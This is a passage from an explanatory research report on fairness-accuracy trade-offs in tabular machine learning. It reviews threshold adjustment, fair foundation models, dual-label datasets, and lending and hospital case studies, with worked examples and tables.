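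Suppose a new method based on boosted trees has 80% accuracy with a 5-point gap, while group-specific thresholds on a logistic regression give 76% accuracy with no gap. The new method appears to be four points better. Researchers can keep the new method's scores but reset each group's threshold to whatever value gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. Cruz and Hardt call this step unprocessing. If it gives 82% accuracy, and the logistic regression has 79% without a fairness constraint, three of the four points come from the better base model. The fourth may come from the 5-point gap that the new method was allowed to keep. To test the new training procedure, researchers should also set thresholds on the unprocessed scores that allow a 5-point gap. If those thresholds reach 80%, the procedure is no more accurate than adjusting thresholds alone.

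The experiment used logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and boosted trees as base models. Cruz and Hardt combined them with two methods that change the data (learned fair representations and a correlation remover) and three that change the training (exponentiated gradient, a grid search over the same kind of prices, and FairGBM, which adds constraints to boosted trees). Together with the unmodified models, this made 20 combinations. The data were the five ACS tasks, with four racial groups, and MEPS, with three. They repeated the ACS experiments with only White and Black people, which made 11 evaluations in total. In each one, they

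1. trained 50 models per combination with randomly chosen settings, or 1,000 models, on 60% of the data (about half for MEPS);
2. unprocessed every model on separate validation data;
3. chose the single most accurate unprocessed model, regardless of its fairness;
4. set group-specific thresholds on that model for each permitted gap, in steps of one point; and
5. compared the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on test data.

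The gap was the largest difference between any two groups in either recall or false positive rate. For a permitted gap r, the thresholds minimise the total cost of false positives and false negatives while keeping the gap at or below r. Finding them is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can usually solve here in seconds. Exponentiated gradient took ten to a hundred times as long to train as its base model.

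In all 11 evaluations, the curve from the most accurate model matched or beat every other model, within 95% confidence intervals. The theory predicts this when the scores are close to the true probabilities. Boosted trees were the best base model on all five ACS tasks. No model based on logistic regression was close enough to the curve to appear in the detailed plots of the region with high accuracy and small gaps.

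The differences between base models are large. The table below compares Ding and colleagues' logistic regression figures, from the first section, with those for Cruz and Hardt's best models. None of these models has a fairness constraint. The samples are not identical, because Cruz and Hardt kept only the four largest racial groups.

| Task | Logistic regression | Best model | Difference (points) |
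|---|---|---|---|
| ACSTravelTime | 57.4% | 71.3% | 13.9 |
| ACSEmployment | 74.3% | 83.1% | 8.8 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 75.6% | 80.8% | 5.2 |
| ACSMobility | 73.7% | 77.0% | 3.3 |

Most of the losses reported for fairness methods on logistic regression and trees are smaller than these differences between base models. A study that tests one method on boosted trees and another on logistic regression can therefore reverse the ranking of the two methods by swapping the base models. Training time can also affect a comparison. Some of the fairness methods had higher test accuracy than unconstrained boosted trees, and Cruz and Hardt suggest that one reason may be that the fairness methods trained for much longer.

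The size of the gap also depends on which groups are compared. On ACSIncome, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points across four racial groups but 16 points between White and Black people. On ACSMobility and ACSEmployment, the White–Black gap was below one point before any intervention, so a method tested there has almost no gap to reduce.

### Where group-specific thresholds fall short

A lender that doesn't ask for race, or isn't allowed to use it, cannot apply group-specific thresholds. It can still use logistic regressions and trees that need group membership only during training, or the personal thresholds of Menon and Williamson.

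Exact equalized odds can also require random decisions. Suppose that at a false positive rate of 15%, the best thresholds give a recall of 75% in group A and 60% in group B. To match B exactly, the lender has to level A down to a recall of 60% while keeping its false positive rate at 15%. A stricter threshold would lower both rates, so the lender has to randomise some of A's decisions instead. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of 5 points removed the need for randomisation.

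The result may not hold for single decision trees. The study did not use them as base models, and their thresholds can only move in large steps. The result may also fail on small datasets, where scores can be further from the true probabilities. The confidence intervals on MEPS, the smallest dataset, were wide. Other researchers have constructed cases in which thresholds are not the best method, though no such case appeared among the 11,000 trained models.

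The study measures accuracy and equalized odds, and so does not show what happened to each group's recall. The method does let a user favour recall, through the costs of the two kinds of error. If the scores are accurate probabilities in every group, the best threshold without a fairness constraint is the same for everyone:

cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

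If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful acceptance, the threshold for approving a loan falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so more qualified people in every group get loans before any fairness adjustment.

### Fair tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained once on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Given labelled rows from a new table, it predicts the remaining labels without further training. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) built FairTFM, a model of this kind that also reduces gaps between groups. They picked a random column of each artificial table to stand in for sex or race, and trained the network to predict the label while making that column hard to recover from its internal representation. A weight λ sets the strength of the second aim. FairTFM makes predictions about people without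 data on which group they belong to.

The evaluation covered 120 tasks, one for each combination of five ACS problems, eight US states and three group attributes (sex, race and age). Neither the classical models, which ran with default settings, nor TabICLv2, a leading foundation model, had a fairness intervention.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates (points) | Gap in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
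| TabICLv2 | 77.1% | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Random forest | 74.5% | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 11.6 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 2.5 |

The unconstrained models have similar gaps and differ mainly in accuracy. FairTFM with λ = 0.7 matches logistic regression in accuracy and has gaps about 30% smaller, but it is 1.6 points less accurate than a random forest. With λ = 25, the recall gap nearly closes, but accuracy is 5.7 points below the forest's. Always predicting the majority answer is right about 64% of the time on average across the five tasks nationally. The forest beats that baseline by roughly ten points, and FairTFM with λ = 25 keeps about half of that lead.

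The comparison is closer with classical models that have their own fairness constraints. Kenfack and colleagues applied exponentiated gradient to logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on income data from Alabama. FairTFM matched or beat these models on the recall and equalized odds gaps for sex, but they had the better trade-off on both gaps for age. On twelve tasks from other datasets, exponentiated gradient lowered XGBoost's chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one from 80% to about 70%, while FairTFM with λ = 0.7 stayed at 80%. Exponentiated gradient produces a random mixture of yes/no classifiers, which gives few distinct scores and so ranks cases less well. This loss matters most to a lender that ranks applicants.

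By Cruz and Hardt's reasoning, the harder method for FairTFM to beat is TabICLv2 with group-specific thresholds, since TabICLv2 is 4.2 points more accurate before the thresholds are applied. Those thresholds require knowing each applicant's group, so the case for FairTFM is strongest when a lender doesn't have that information.

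## Experiments that score the same classifier against two sets of labels

The benchmark studies measure accuracy against the recorded labels, so a classifier loses accuracy when it correctly accepts qualified people whom the records wrongly mark as unqualified. Measuring this effect requires two labels for each person, the recorded label and a more trustworthy one kept out of training. Researchers call a table with both labels a dual-label dataset.

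### The lender with corrected labels

Suppose the lender's labels come from a credit officer who, when in doubt, recorded applicants from group B as unqualified. Group B has 120 qualified applicants, but the officer recorded only 80 of them as qualified. Most of the other 40 are borderline cases. Of these 40, the baseline model accepts 10, Intervention 1 accepts the same 10 and another 25, and both reject the last 5. The labels for group A are correct.

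| | Baseline model | Intervention 1 (more of B) | Intervention 2 (fewer of A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, recorded labels | 82.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy, corrected labels | 80.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| Recall in B, recorded labels | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Recall in B, corrected labels | 41.7% | 79.2% | 41.7% |

Intervention 1 accepts 60 extra people, of whom 20 are qualified according to the recorded labels and 45 according to the corrected ones. Its two-point loss on the recorded labels therefore becomes a three-point gain on the corrected ones. The two interventions tie on the recorded labels but are five points apart on the corrected ones. The theorems' minimum losses assume trusted labels and do not limit a gain of this kind.

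The size of the gain depends on which applicants the officer mislabelled. If the officer had missed a third of B's qualified applicants at random, the baseline model and Intervention 1 would both score 82.0% on the corrected labels, so the intervention would show neither a loss nor a gain.

Label bias means that the labels are wrong, and selection bias means that the rows are an unrepresentative sample of the population. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) illustrates label bias with a US health care algorithm that used medical spending to estimate medical need. Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score, because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. The paper's example of possible selection bias is a Dutch tax model for detecting benefit fraud. Its data relied heavily on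 tips from citizens, who may have reported foreign nationals more readily than Dutch people.

### When a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) use a model with four assumptions to study whether training on biased records with a fairness constraint can produce the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels.

- Each group has its own best classifier, and both of these accept the same share of their group.
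- A person's true label disagrees with the best classifier's decision with probability η. This probability is the same in both groups and for everyone in them, so the groups have equal base rates.
- Only B's records are biased. Qualified people in B lose their positive label with probability ν, or drop out of the data with some other probability, in both cases at random.
- The training data are unlimited.

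If η = 0.1 and ν = 0.5, then of every 100 people in B whom the best classifier accepts, 90 are qualified, but half of those 90 are recorded as unqualified. The records therefore show 45 qualified and 55 unqualified people. A classifier trained only for accuracy on these records rejects everyone in B, because rejecting these 100 people matches the recorded label 55 times.

Training can also be constrained to satisfy equal opportunity, measured on the same biased records. The best classifier still satisfies the constraint, because the qualified people in B who kept their label are a random half of all qualified people there, so its recall is the same for that half as for the whole. Refusing everyone in B would make recall there zero, so the constraint would force the classifier to refuse everyone in A as well. At the lender, the best classifier accepts 150 people from A, 135 of them qualified,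 for every 100 from B. Refusing all 250 would count as wrong 180 times and right 70 times on the biased records, so training keeps the best classifier.

In general, if B's share of the population is r and the only fault is mislabelling, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

The left side is the surplus of recorded positives over recorded negatives among the people whom the best classifier accepts. For the lender it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 0.44, which matches (180 − 70) / 250. With η = 0.3 and ν = 0.9 the left side is about −0.10, and the constrained training refuses everyone in both groups. Constrained training recovers the best classifier under any amount of bias against B if B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3. For the lender, where B is 40% of the population, η would have to be below 1/6.

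Equalized odds rules out the best classifier when some qualified people in B are labelled unqualified. The best classifier accepts these people, but they are recorded as false positives, so its measured false positive rate is higher in B than in A. If qualified people are missing from the data but nobody is mislabelled, equalized odds works under the same condition as equal opportunity.

Blum and Stangl also consider a form of reweighing that raises the weight of B's positive rows until B's base rate matches A's. It corrects either fault alone but can fail when both occur. Suppose 100 of 400 people in B are qualified, the data omit two-thirds of the unqualified people, and half of the qualified people are mislabeled as unqualified. The records then show 50 qualified and 150 unqualified people. The base rate is still 25%, the same as in A, so reweighing changes nothing.

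This result depends largely on the assumption of equal base rates, which Blum and Stangl concede may not be realistic everywhere. For the lender, equal base rates would mean that the whole recorded gap between 40% and 20% comes from faulty records. The result also depends on the assumption that errors are random. The credit officer mislabelled mostly borderline applicants, so Intervention 1, which has equal recall in both groups on the recorded labels, has a recall of 79% in B and 75% in A on the corrected ones.

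### Which measure suits which bias

Favier and colleagues start from a hypothetical fair world whose labels satisfy some fairness criterion, and ask how label bias and selection bias distort it. In their model, label bias changes only the labels. A classifier's selection rates don't depend on the labels it is scored against, so label bias doesn't change the gap in selection rates between groups. If base rates are equal in the fair world, closing this gap is therefore the right goal.

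Selection bias changes the mix of people in the data, so closing the gap in acceptance rates between groups can make a fair classifier unfair. Suppose that half of each group has a steady job, and that in both groups 80% of people with steady jobs and 20% of the others are qualified. The best classifier accepts everyone with a steady job, which is 50% of each group. Now suppose that half of group B's qualified people are missing from the data.

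| Group B | Steady job: qualified / unqualified | No steady job: qualified / unqualified | Share with a steady job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (400) | 160 / 40 | 40 / 160 | 50% |
| In the data (300) | 80 / 40 | 20 / 160 | 40% |

On these data, the best classifier accepts 40% of B and 50% of A. To reach demographic parity without refusing anyone in A, the lender has to accept 30 more people from B, none of whom has a steady job. The new rule accepts about 58% of the whole of B, so the constraint creates an eight-point gap where none existed. Favier and colleagues prove that this happens in general when selection bias works against only one group, except when the columns carry no information about the label. An equal opportunity constraint would not have changed the best classifier, because its recall in the data is 80% in both groups.

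Reweighing comes closer here because its weights undo selection bias when the overall base rate in the data is correct. If A has 600 people, half of them qualified, the weights in B are 1.33 for qualified rows and 0.83 for unqualified ones. These weights raise the qualified share among B's steady job holders from 67% to 76%, while the true share is 80%.

Blum and Stangl list demographic parity as failing under mislabelling as well, but this doesn't follow from their model. The best classifiers for the two groups accept equal shares of their groups, and mislabelling doesn't change those shares, so the classifiers still satisfy demographic parity on the biased records. Their worked counterexample instead involves people missing from the records.

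Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, also examine errors that favour the advantaged group. The table below combines their results with those of Blum and Stangl. "Holds" means that a classifier that satisfies the criterion on the biased records also satisfies it on the true ones, provided the errors are random.

| Fault in the records | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
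|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in B marked unqualified | holds | holds | fails |
| Unqualified people in A marked qualified | holds | fails | fails |
| Qualified people in B missing | fails | holds | holds |

A fairness criterion met on biased data also holds in the population if the records still contain a random sample of the people it is calculated from. But if the data understate the credit scores of everyone in group B, Liao and Naghizadeh find that in general none of the three criteria carries over.

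To choose a row of this table, a lender needs to know what went wrong, and the records can sometimes rule out an explanation. One toy dataset from Favier and colleagues has these shares of positive labels:

| | Bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 of 10 | 24 of 32 | 21 of 21 | 71% |
| Women | 0 of 20 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 9 | 27% |

No man with a bachelor's degree has a positive label, and no man with a doctorate has a negative one. Random mislabelling of men would have produced at least some of these cases, so the men's 71% positive rate must be correct. Two-thirds of women with doctorates have a positive label, so at most a third of qualified women can have lost theirs, and the true rate for women is at most 41%. Label bias therefore cannot have produced these data from equal base rates.

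The data do fit a different assumption, that men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be qualified. At every degree level, the share of women with a positive label is two-thirds of the men's share, as it would be if a third of qualified women had lost that label. Correcting this raises the women's base rate to 41% and leaves a gap of 31 points, so forcing demographic parity would overcorrect. Real records rarely allow this test, because it needs the exact probability of a positive label for every combination of columns and because, as Favier and colleagues show, several different biases can fit the same data.

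### Simulations scored on both labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, ran the experiment that prompted much of this theory. They simulated data in which the true label was independent of the group, then flipped some labels to create a biased copy. They also treated the COMPAS labels as true, dropped rows until the groups had equal base rates, and flipped labels there too. They then trained an ordinary classifier and three fair ones on the biased labels. The fair classifiers were a logistic regression with reweighing, a model with a penalty on the squared difference between the groups' average scores, and a model that applied the same penalty to extra unlabeled rows.

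On the biased labels, fairer models sometimes had a lower F1, which is the usual trade-off. On the true labels, the fair models scored higher than the ordinary one, and the gap grew as more labels were flipped. But when Wick and colleagues kept the original COMPAS base rates, which differ between groups, fairness at first lowered F1 on the true labels and raised it only once label bias was severe.

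In a second experiment, they held label bias at 20% and made positive examples from the protected group rarer in the training data. Reweighing and the ordinary penalty both overcorrected, favouring the protected group, and F1 fell on both sets of labels. Favier and colleagues later explained this overcorrection. The penalty on unlabelled rows kept selection rates nearly equal throughout, because those rows had no selection bias. A lender could use this method only if it had a representative sample of applicants, though it would not need their outcomes.

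NeurIPS reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas but remained dissatisfied with its technical contribution and experiments. The simulations show that fairness and accuracy can rise together, but not how often they do in real data.

Two later experiments used the types of model relevant to this report. Favier and colleagues trained random forests on simulated data with equal base rates and scored them on the fair labels. Reweighing did poorly under selection bias, the type of bias it should handle best. They had no theoretical explanation but suspected that random forests respond less to weights than other models do. Adversarial debiasing worked best under label bias but harmed one of the groups under selection bias.

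Liao and Naghizadeh flipped labels in the training rows of Adult and German Credit, treated the original labels as true, and fitted logistic regressions with exponentiated gradient. When they flipped the labels of qualified people in the disadvantaged group, models that met demographic parity or equal opportunity on the flipped labels also met it on the true labels. This did not hold for equalized odds. Both results match the theory. At some levels of bias, the constrained models were more accurate than the unconstrained one. Liao and Naghizadeh suggest that the constraint keeps the model from fitting the biased labels too closely. The original labels of both datasets may themselves be biased, so "true" means only that they had not been flipped in this experiment.

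### Human guesses and exam results

Real prejudice may not resemble randomly flipped labels, so Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, collected biased labels from people. They used public data on Portuguese secondary school students, which include family background, free time, study habits and exam grades. Participants read descriptions of the students and predicted how well they would do. The resulting dataset, SchoolPerformance, has two labels for each of 856 students, one for whether the participants' prediction implied a pass and one for whether the student actually passed.

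In the thesis *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, Lenders (2024) reports that the guesses were biased against boys. Lenders gives three reasons for treating the exam results as fair with respect to sex. Every student could sit the exam, teachers usually mark to a fixed scheme, and the pass rate was 84.3% for girls and only about 3.5 points lower for boys. Even so, the exam results can reflect unequal chances to prepare, for example if only some families could afford a tutor.

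Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used these data to test ten interventions at several strengths. They trained a small neural network on the guesses and scored it on held-out students against both the guesses and the exam results, averaging five random splits. Fairer models were less accurate against the guesses but more accurate against the exam results. The methods with the better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the exam results, so a researcher who had only the guesses would have recommended the wrong methods. In Lenders's smaller comparison, some interventions that looked good on the biased labels also did not do well on the exam results.

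This is the most direct evidence that the trade-off can reverse with real human bias, but one small dataset is not enough to establish how common that is. If a fifth of the students were held out, the test set would have 171 people, so one changed decision would move accuracy by 0.6 points. The standard error at 80% accuracy would be about 3 points per split. The model was a neural network, so the size of any gain for logistic regression or trees is unknown.

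The high pass rate may also explain part of the gain. Predicting that everyone passes would be right for more than 80% of the students and would leave no gap in selection rates. If the guesses were too pessimistic overall, any method that passed more students would gain accuracy on the exam results, whether or not it corrected a bias against boys. Comparing each method with a classifier that passes everyone, and reporting recall by sex, would separate the two effects. The guesses came from study participants who never saw the students' exam papers, while a loan officer or a teacher usually has more information and may make different mistakes.

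### Dual-label data since SchoolPerformance

In March 2026, Legast, Calders and Fouss wrote in *No evaluation without fair representation* that dual-label datasets based on real data were still "very scarce", and named only SchoolPerformance. They instead took real data with little difference between groups, treated it as fair and added a known bias. They used two versions of the Portuguese student data (649 and 532 rows) and two courses from the Open University, a British distance-learning university (7,040 and 7,632 rows).

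To create label bias, they lower the scores of one group and apply the pass mark again:

biased score = score − β × (half the range of scores) + random noise

The subtraction applies only to the disadvantaged group, here boys or men. If grades run from 0 to 20 and β = 0.3, a boy loses 3 points before noise is added, so a 12 drops below the pass mark of 10 but a 15 still passes. Like the credit officer's bias, this one affects borderline cases, and it is arguably more realistic than random flips. Legast and colleagues also created three forms of selection bias by removing members of the disadvantaged group at random, removing those with low scores more often, or removing that group's passes together with the other group's fails.

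They then trained decision trees, random forests and neural networks on the biased data, with and without eight interventions on the data or the outputs. On the fair test sets, they found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Label bias distorted accuracy and equalized odds but not the gap in selection rates, as Favier and colleagues had predicted. Selection bias distorted every measure, though usually by less. When low scorers were missing, the gap in selection rates looked smaller than it was. How well an intervention worked depended on the type of bias, so a ranking of interventions under one type may not hold under another.

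These results extend the earlier simulations to trees and forests on real columns, but they depend on which datasets Legast and colleagues chose. In all four, the groups' true pass rates differ by less than six points, so enforcing demographic parity can lower accuracy on the fair labels only slightly. The experiments do not rule out a trade-off where true base rates differ widely.

A second label is harder to obtain for lending data than for exam data. As Lenders points out, every student can sit an exam, but an applicant who is refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it.

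## Studies on data from public agencies, lenders and hospitals

An agency with money to help 500 people can't accept everyone who scores above a threshold, and a lender loses more on some mistakes than on others. Studies of such organisations' records have reported losses from debiasing that range from almost nothing to more than half of a lender's profit. Much of that range reflects which performance measure the researchers chose and how far they closed the gap between groups.

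### Four programmes with a fixed list

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four settings where resources cover a fixed number of cases. Three came from their work with governments. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health outreach to people likely to return to jail, San Jose, California, had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect first, and El Salvador's Ministry of Education wanted to support students likely to leave school. For the fourth, they used public data from DonorsChoose, a site where teachers ask for donations, and imagined a service that advises projects likely to miss their funding goal.

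| | Jail outreach | Housing inspection | School dropout | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted event | Jail booking within a year | Violation within a year | No return next school year | Not funded within four months |
| Cases in the data | 61,192 | 4,593 | 801,242 | 210,310 |
| Base rate | 12% | 43% | 25% | 24% |
| Length of the list | 500 | 500 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Groups compared | Race | Income of the area | Over-age and other students | Poverty level of the school |
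| Test periods | 10 | 9 | 5 | 10 |

A positive label here means need, and the favourable outcome is a place on the list. The performance measure is precision in the top k, the share of the k highest-scoring cases whose label is positive. With k fixed, each extra correct name on the list also means one fewer missed case, so precision, recall and accuracy rise and fall together, but by very different amounts. The El Salvador data cover about 300,000 students a year, of whom roughly 75,000 leave. On a list of 10,000, losing one point of precision means missing 100 more of these students, a loss the ministry would notice, but it lowers recall by only 0.13 points and accuracy by only 0.07 points.

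The experiment repeats the same steps as time moves forward.

1. Train many models on records up to a certain date. Logistic regression and random forests competed in all four settings, and single decision trees in three.
2. Score the cases of the next period and rank each group separately. For every position in a group's ranking, calculate the group's recall if the list stopped there. Merge the groups in order of that recall and take the first k cases. This fixes how many places each group gets.
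3. Pick the model with the highest precision under that allocation.
4. Retrain it on newer records and fill each group's places in a later period that played no part in the choices.

The method in effect sets a separate threshold for each group while keeping the total number selected fixed. Before the adjustment, recall disparities ranged from 50% in favour of white people in the jail data to as much as 250% in the school data. The adjustment largely removed them, and precision in the later periods changed by less than one percentage point in every setting. Because Rodolfa and colleagues picked the most precise model each time, these results don't show whether logistic regression or forests lost more. In an initial test on the jail data, they adjusted every model for a single period, and precision fell by an average of 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.87.

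Equalizing recall takes offers of help away from some people even when the total number of people correctly identified stays the same. Suppose 2,000 white and 1,000 Black residents will return to jail, and the list includes 220 of the first group and 70 of the second, a recall of 11% and 7%. Equal recall with the same total means including about 193 and 97. About 27 white people would lose an offer of help, and about 27 Black people would gain one.

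The t-tests are weaker evidence of "no loss" than they seem. None of the four differences was significant (p-values between 0.47 and 0.84), but each test had only five to ten periods to work with. If precision varies between periods with a standard deviation of 3 points, a test that compares two separate sets of ten periods reaches significance only when the averages differ by at least about 2.8 points, or about 4.4 points with five periods. Such a test would usually miss a real loss of two points. Comparing the two lists period by period is more sensitive, since a year that is hard to predict is hard for both. The small size of the observed changes is better evidence than the p-values, and a confidence interval for the difference would show how large a loss the data can rule out.

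### How the loss depends on the budget

When the list has a fixed length, equalising recall means removing some people and adding the same number of others:

loss of precision = (people swapped / k) × (average probability of those removed − average probability of those added)

Suppose a model selects 500 people using a probability cut-off of 0.50. Equalizing recall requires cut-offs of 0.52 for one group and 0.48 for the other, which replaces 40 of the people selected. Those removed have an average probability of 0.51 and those added 0.49, so the expected loss is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 true positives, or 0.16 percentage points of precision.

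Rodolfa and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation for their result but don't test it. A short list has a high cut-off, and people with positive labels are common just above and below it, so a small shift in the thresholds moves enough of them to equalise recall. Rodolfa and colleagues expect a larger loss where the columns predict the label much worse for one group than for the other.

The lender from the mathematical section is such a case. Its applicants' probabilities of being qualified are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 in group A and between 0 and 0.4 in group B, and 320 of the 1,000 are qualified. For four budgets, the table compares the list with the largest number of qualified people to the best list that has equal recall in both groups.

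| Loans available | Precision, best list | Precision, equal recall | Recall, best list | Recall, equal recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 76.0% | 62.1% | 14.3% | 11.6% |
| 300 | 60.0% | 54.4% | 56.3% | 51.0% |
| 600 | 45.7% | 44.8% | 85.7% | 84.0% |
| 900 | 35.2% | 35.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |

With 60 loans, 24 places pass from A to B, and the people who lose them are almost twice as likely to repay as the people who gain them. Precision drops by 14 points, but recall drops by less than 3, because so short a list reaches few qualified people anyway. Recall drops most at 300 loans. With 900, nearly every qualified applicant gets a loan under either rule, and the drop disappears. A fixed budget therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss, and the size of the loss at a given budget can depend on the measure used.

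Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, derive general limits from the same reasoning. Each swap can remove at most one qualified person, so the loss of recall is at most the number of swaps divided by the number of qualified people. The number of swaps cannot exceed the length of the list, the number of people left off it, or the size of the smaller group. The loss of recall is therefore small when the list is very short or very long, or when one group is very small. The limit is not useful for precision when the list is short.

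They also trained boosted trees on four tabular datasets (Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census and a survey of US law students) and enforced fairness at every selection rate from 1% to 100%. On average over those rates, requiring equal recall lowered precision by 0.3 to 1.4 points, and requiring equal selection rates lowered it by 0.5 to 2.8. Precision fell most at low selection rates on Adult and COMPAS, at middle rates on the Dutch data, and at high rates on the law data. When they added random noise to the disadvantaged group's columns on Adult, the loss grew, and it grew faster for equal recall than for equal selection rates. Goethals and colleagues agree only partly with Rodolfa's team, because they find a negligible loss on very short lists only when the base rate is much higher than the selection rate and the model predicts well enough.

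Changing the number of people selected can also undo an intervention made earlier in the process. In the jail data, Rodolfa's team trained a model with a constraint on the gap in false negative rates, then selected the 500 people with the highest scores. The recall disparity was no better than with the ordinary model, because the constraint had applied at a different threshold. On the Adult dataset, Goethals and colleagues found that the gap in selection rates varied widely with the threshold for three standard interventions. An agency that changes its list length each year would have to check the gap each time.

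### What lenders lose in ranking and in profit

Lenders often judge a scoring model by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen applicant who repays has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who defaults. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, so it doesn't measure how many qualified applicants the lender accepts or how much its mistakes cost.

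*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) measured that cost directly on seven credit datasets with between 1,000 and 307,511 applicants. Two of the datasets came from financial institutions in the Benelux countries and the UK. The study compared applicants below and above the age of 25, using logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. Its profit formula assumes that the lender earns 26.64% of the amount lent on a repaid loan. It also assumes that the lender loses nothing in 55% of defaults, the whole loan in 10%, and a random share of the loan in the rest, so the average loss per default is 27.5% of the loan. The formula then subtracts the interest the lender misses by refusing people who would have repaid.

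The table gives the average change from the baseline model for five of the eight interventions. The last column is the average gap between the age groups in false positive and false negative rates.

| Intervention | AUC | Profit | Gap in selection rates | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | +0.4% | −4.3% | 12% narrower | 9% narrower |
| Adversarial debiasing | −0.2% | −13.9% | 9% narrower | 3% narrower |
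| Reweighing | −3.2% | −23.0% | 66% narrower | 61% narrower |
| Reject option classification | −8.6% | −30.7% | 75% narrower | 75% narrower |
| Equalized odds post-processing | −16.2% | −59.7% | 26% narrower | 11% wider |

Reweighing, one of the mildest interventions in the benchmark studies, reduced AUC by 3% and profit by 23% on average. A lender's profit depends on a narrow band of applicants near the threshold, where a change in ranking that hardly affects AUC can replace good loans with bad ones. The effect also varied widely between datasets. Kozodoi and colleagues report that profit with reweighing was 13% above the baseline on the Taiwanese credit card data and 49% below it on German Credit. The last row of the table doesn't refute Cruz and Hardt's result that group-specific thresholds match other methods, because the version tested here was designed for exact equality and then failed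 to narrow the error gap on new applicants.

Reducing the gap in error rates to below 20 points lowered profit by an average of 4.9%, while closing it completely lowered profit by more than 35%. The loss grew faster as the gap narrowed, as the theorems predict. The 4.9% is probably optimistic. The baseline's average gap was already below 20 points on three of the seven datasets, so little reduction was needed there. Kozodoi and colleagues also chose the best combinations of model and intervention by their results on the test data, where some combinations look good by luck.

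More recently, Alcarva (2026) studied 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year. Alcarva posted the study, *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, as a preprint in July 2026, and the journal *Risks* has since published a peer-reviewed version. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734. Its selection rate for the marginalised group was 0.67 times that of the other applicants, and its recall for that group was 16.5 points lower, although it did not use the sensitive columns. A neural network ranked applicants better, with an AUC of 0.792, but its selection-rate ratio was worse, at 0.58.

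Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85, above the 0.8 warning line, and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, 2.7 points below the unmodified neural network and 3.1 points above the logistic regression. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off is weaker than people assume. This holds for ranking, but the study measures performance with AUC, F1 and the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities), not profit. Given the seven-dataset study, it would be unsafe to infer a small loss of profit from a small loss of AUC.

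Some lenders cannot use the interventions that reduce accuracy and recall least. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audits a large US online lending platform, with access to every column in the lender's own model. It compares the annual return on loans to different groups. A group whose loans return less has been getting better terms than its risk justifies, and by this test the lender's algorithm favoured Black borrowers and men. Adding race and gender to the risk model would correct the error, but US fair lending law forbids it. The law is also an obstacle to group-specific thresholds.

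In *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) describe a structural conflict between predictive performance and non-discrimination, which arises because the columns that predict risk often correlate with sensitive attributes. They consider the practice of leaving out those attributes largely obsolete, as Alcarva's logistic regression illustrates, and want lenders to state explicitly how they balance performance and non-discrimination.

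Because refused applicants leave no repayment records, none of these credit studies can measure recall for the people a lender turned away.

### Logistic regression and random forests on hospital records

Hospital data allow a direct comparison of two of the three model types. *Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health* (Mosteiro, Kuiper and colleagues, 2022) used 3,192 admissions to the psychiatry department of the University Medical Center Utrecht between 2011 and 2021. The models used the first 14 days of a stay to predict whether the patient would receive benzodiazepines (sedatives that can be addictive) during the rest of it, which happened in 1,980 admissions. The researchers split the data into five parts, keeping each patient's admissions together, and tested on each part in turn. The table shows the gaps between men and women in percentage points.

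| Model | Balanced accuracy | Gap in recall | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.4% | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| with reweighing | 83.0% | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| with prejudice remover | 79.3% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Random forest | 84.3% | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| with reweighing | 84.7% | 0.1 | 7.0 |

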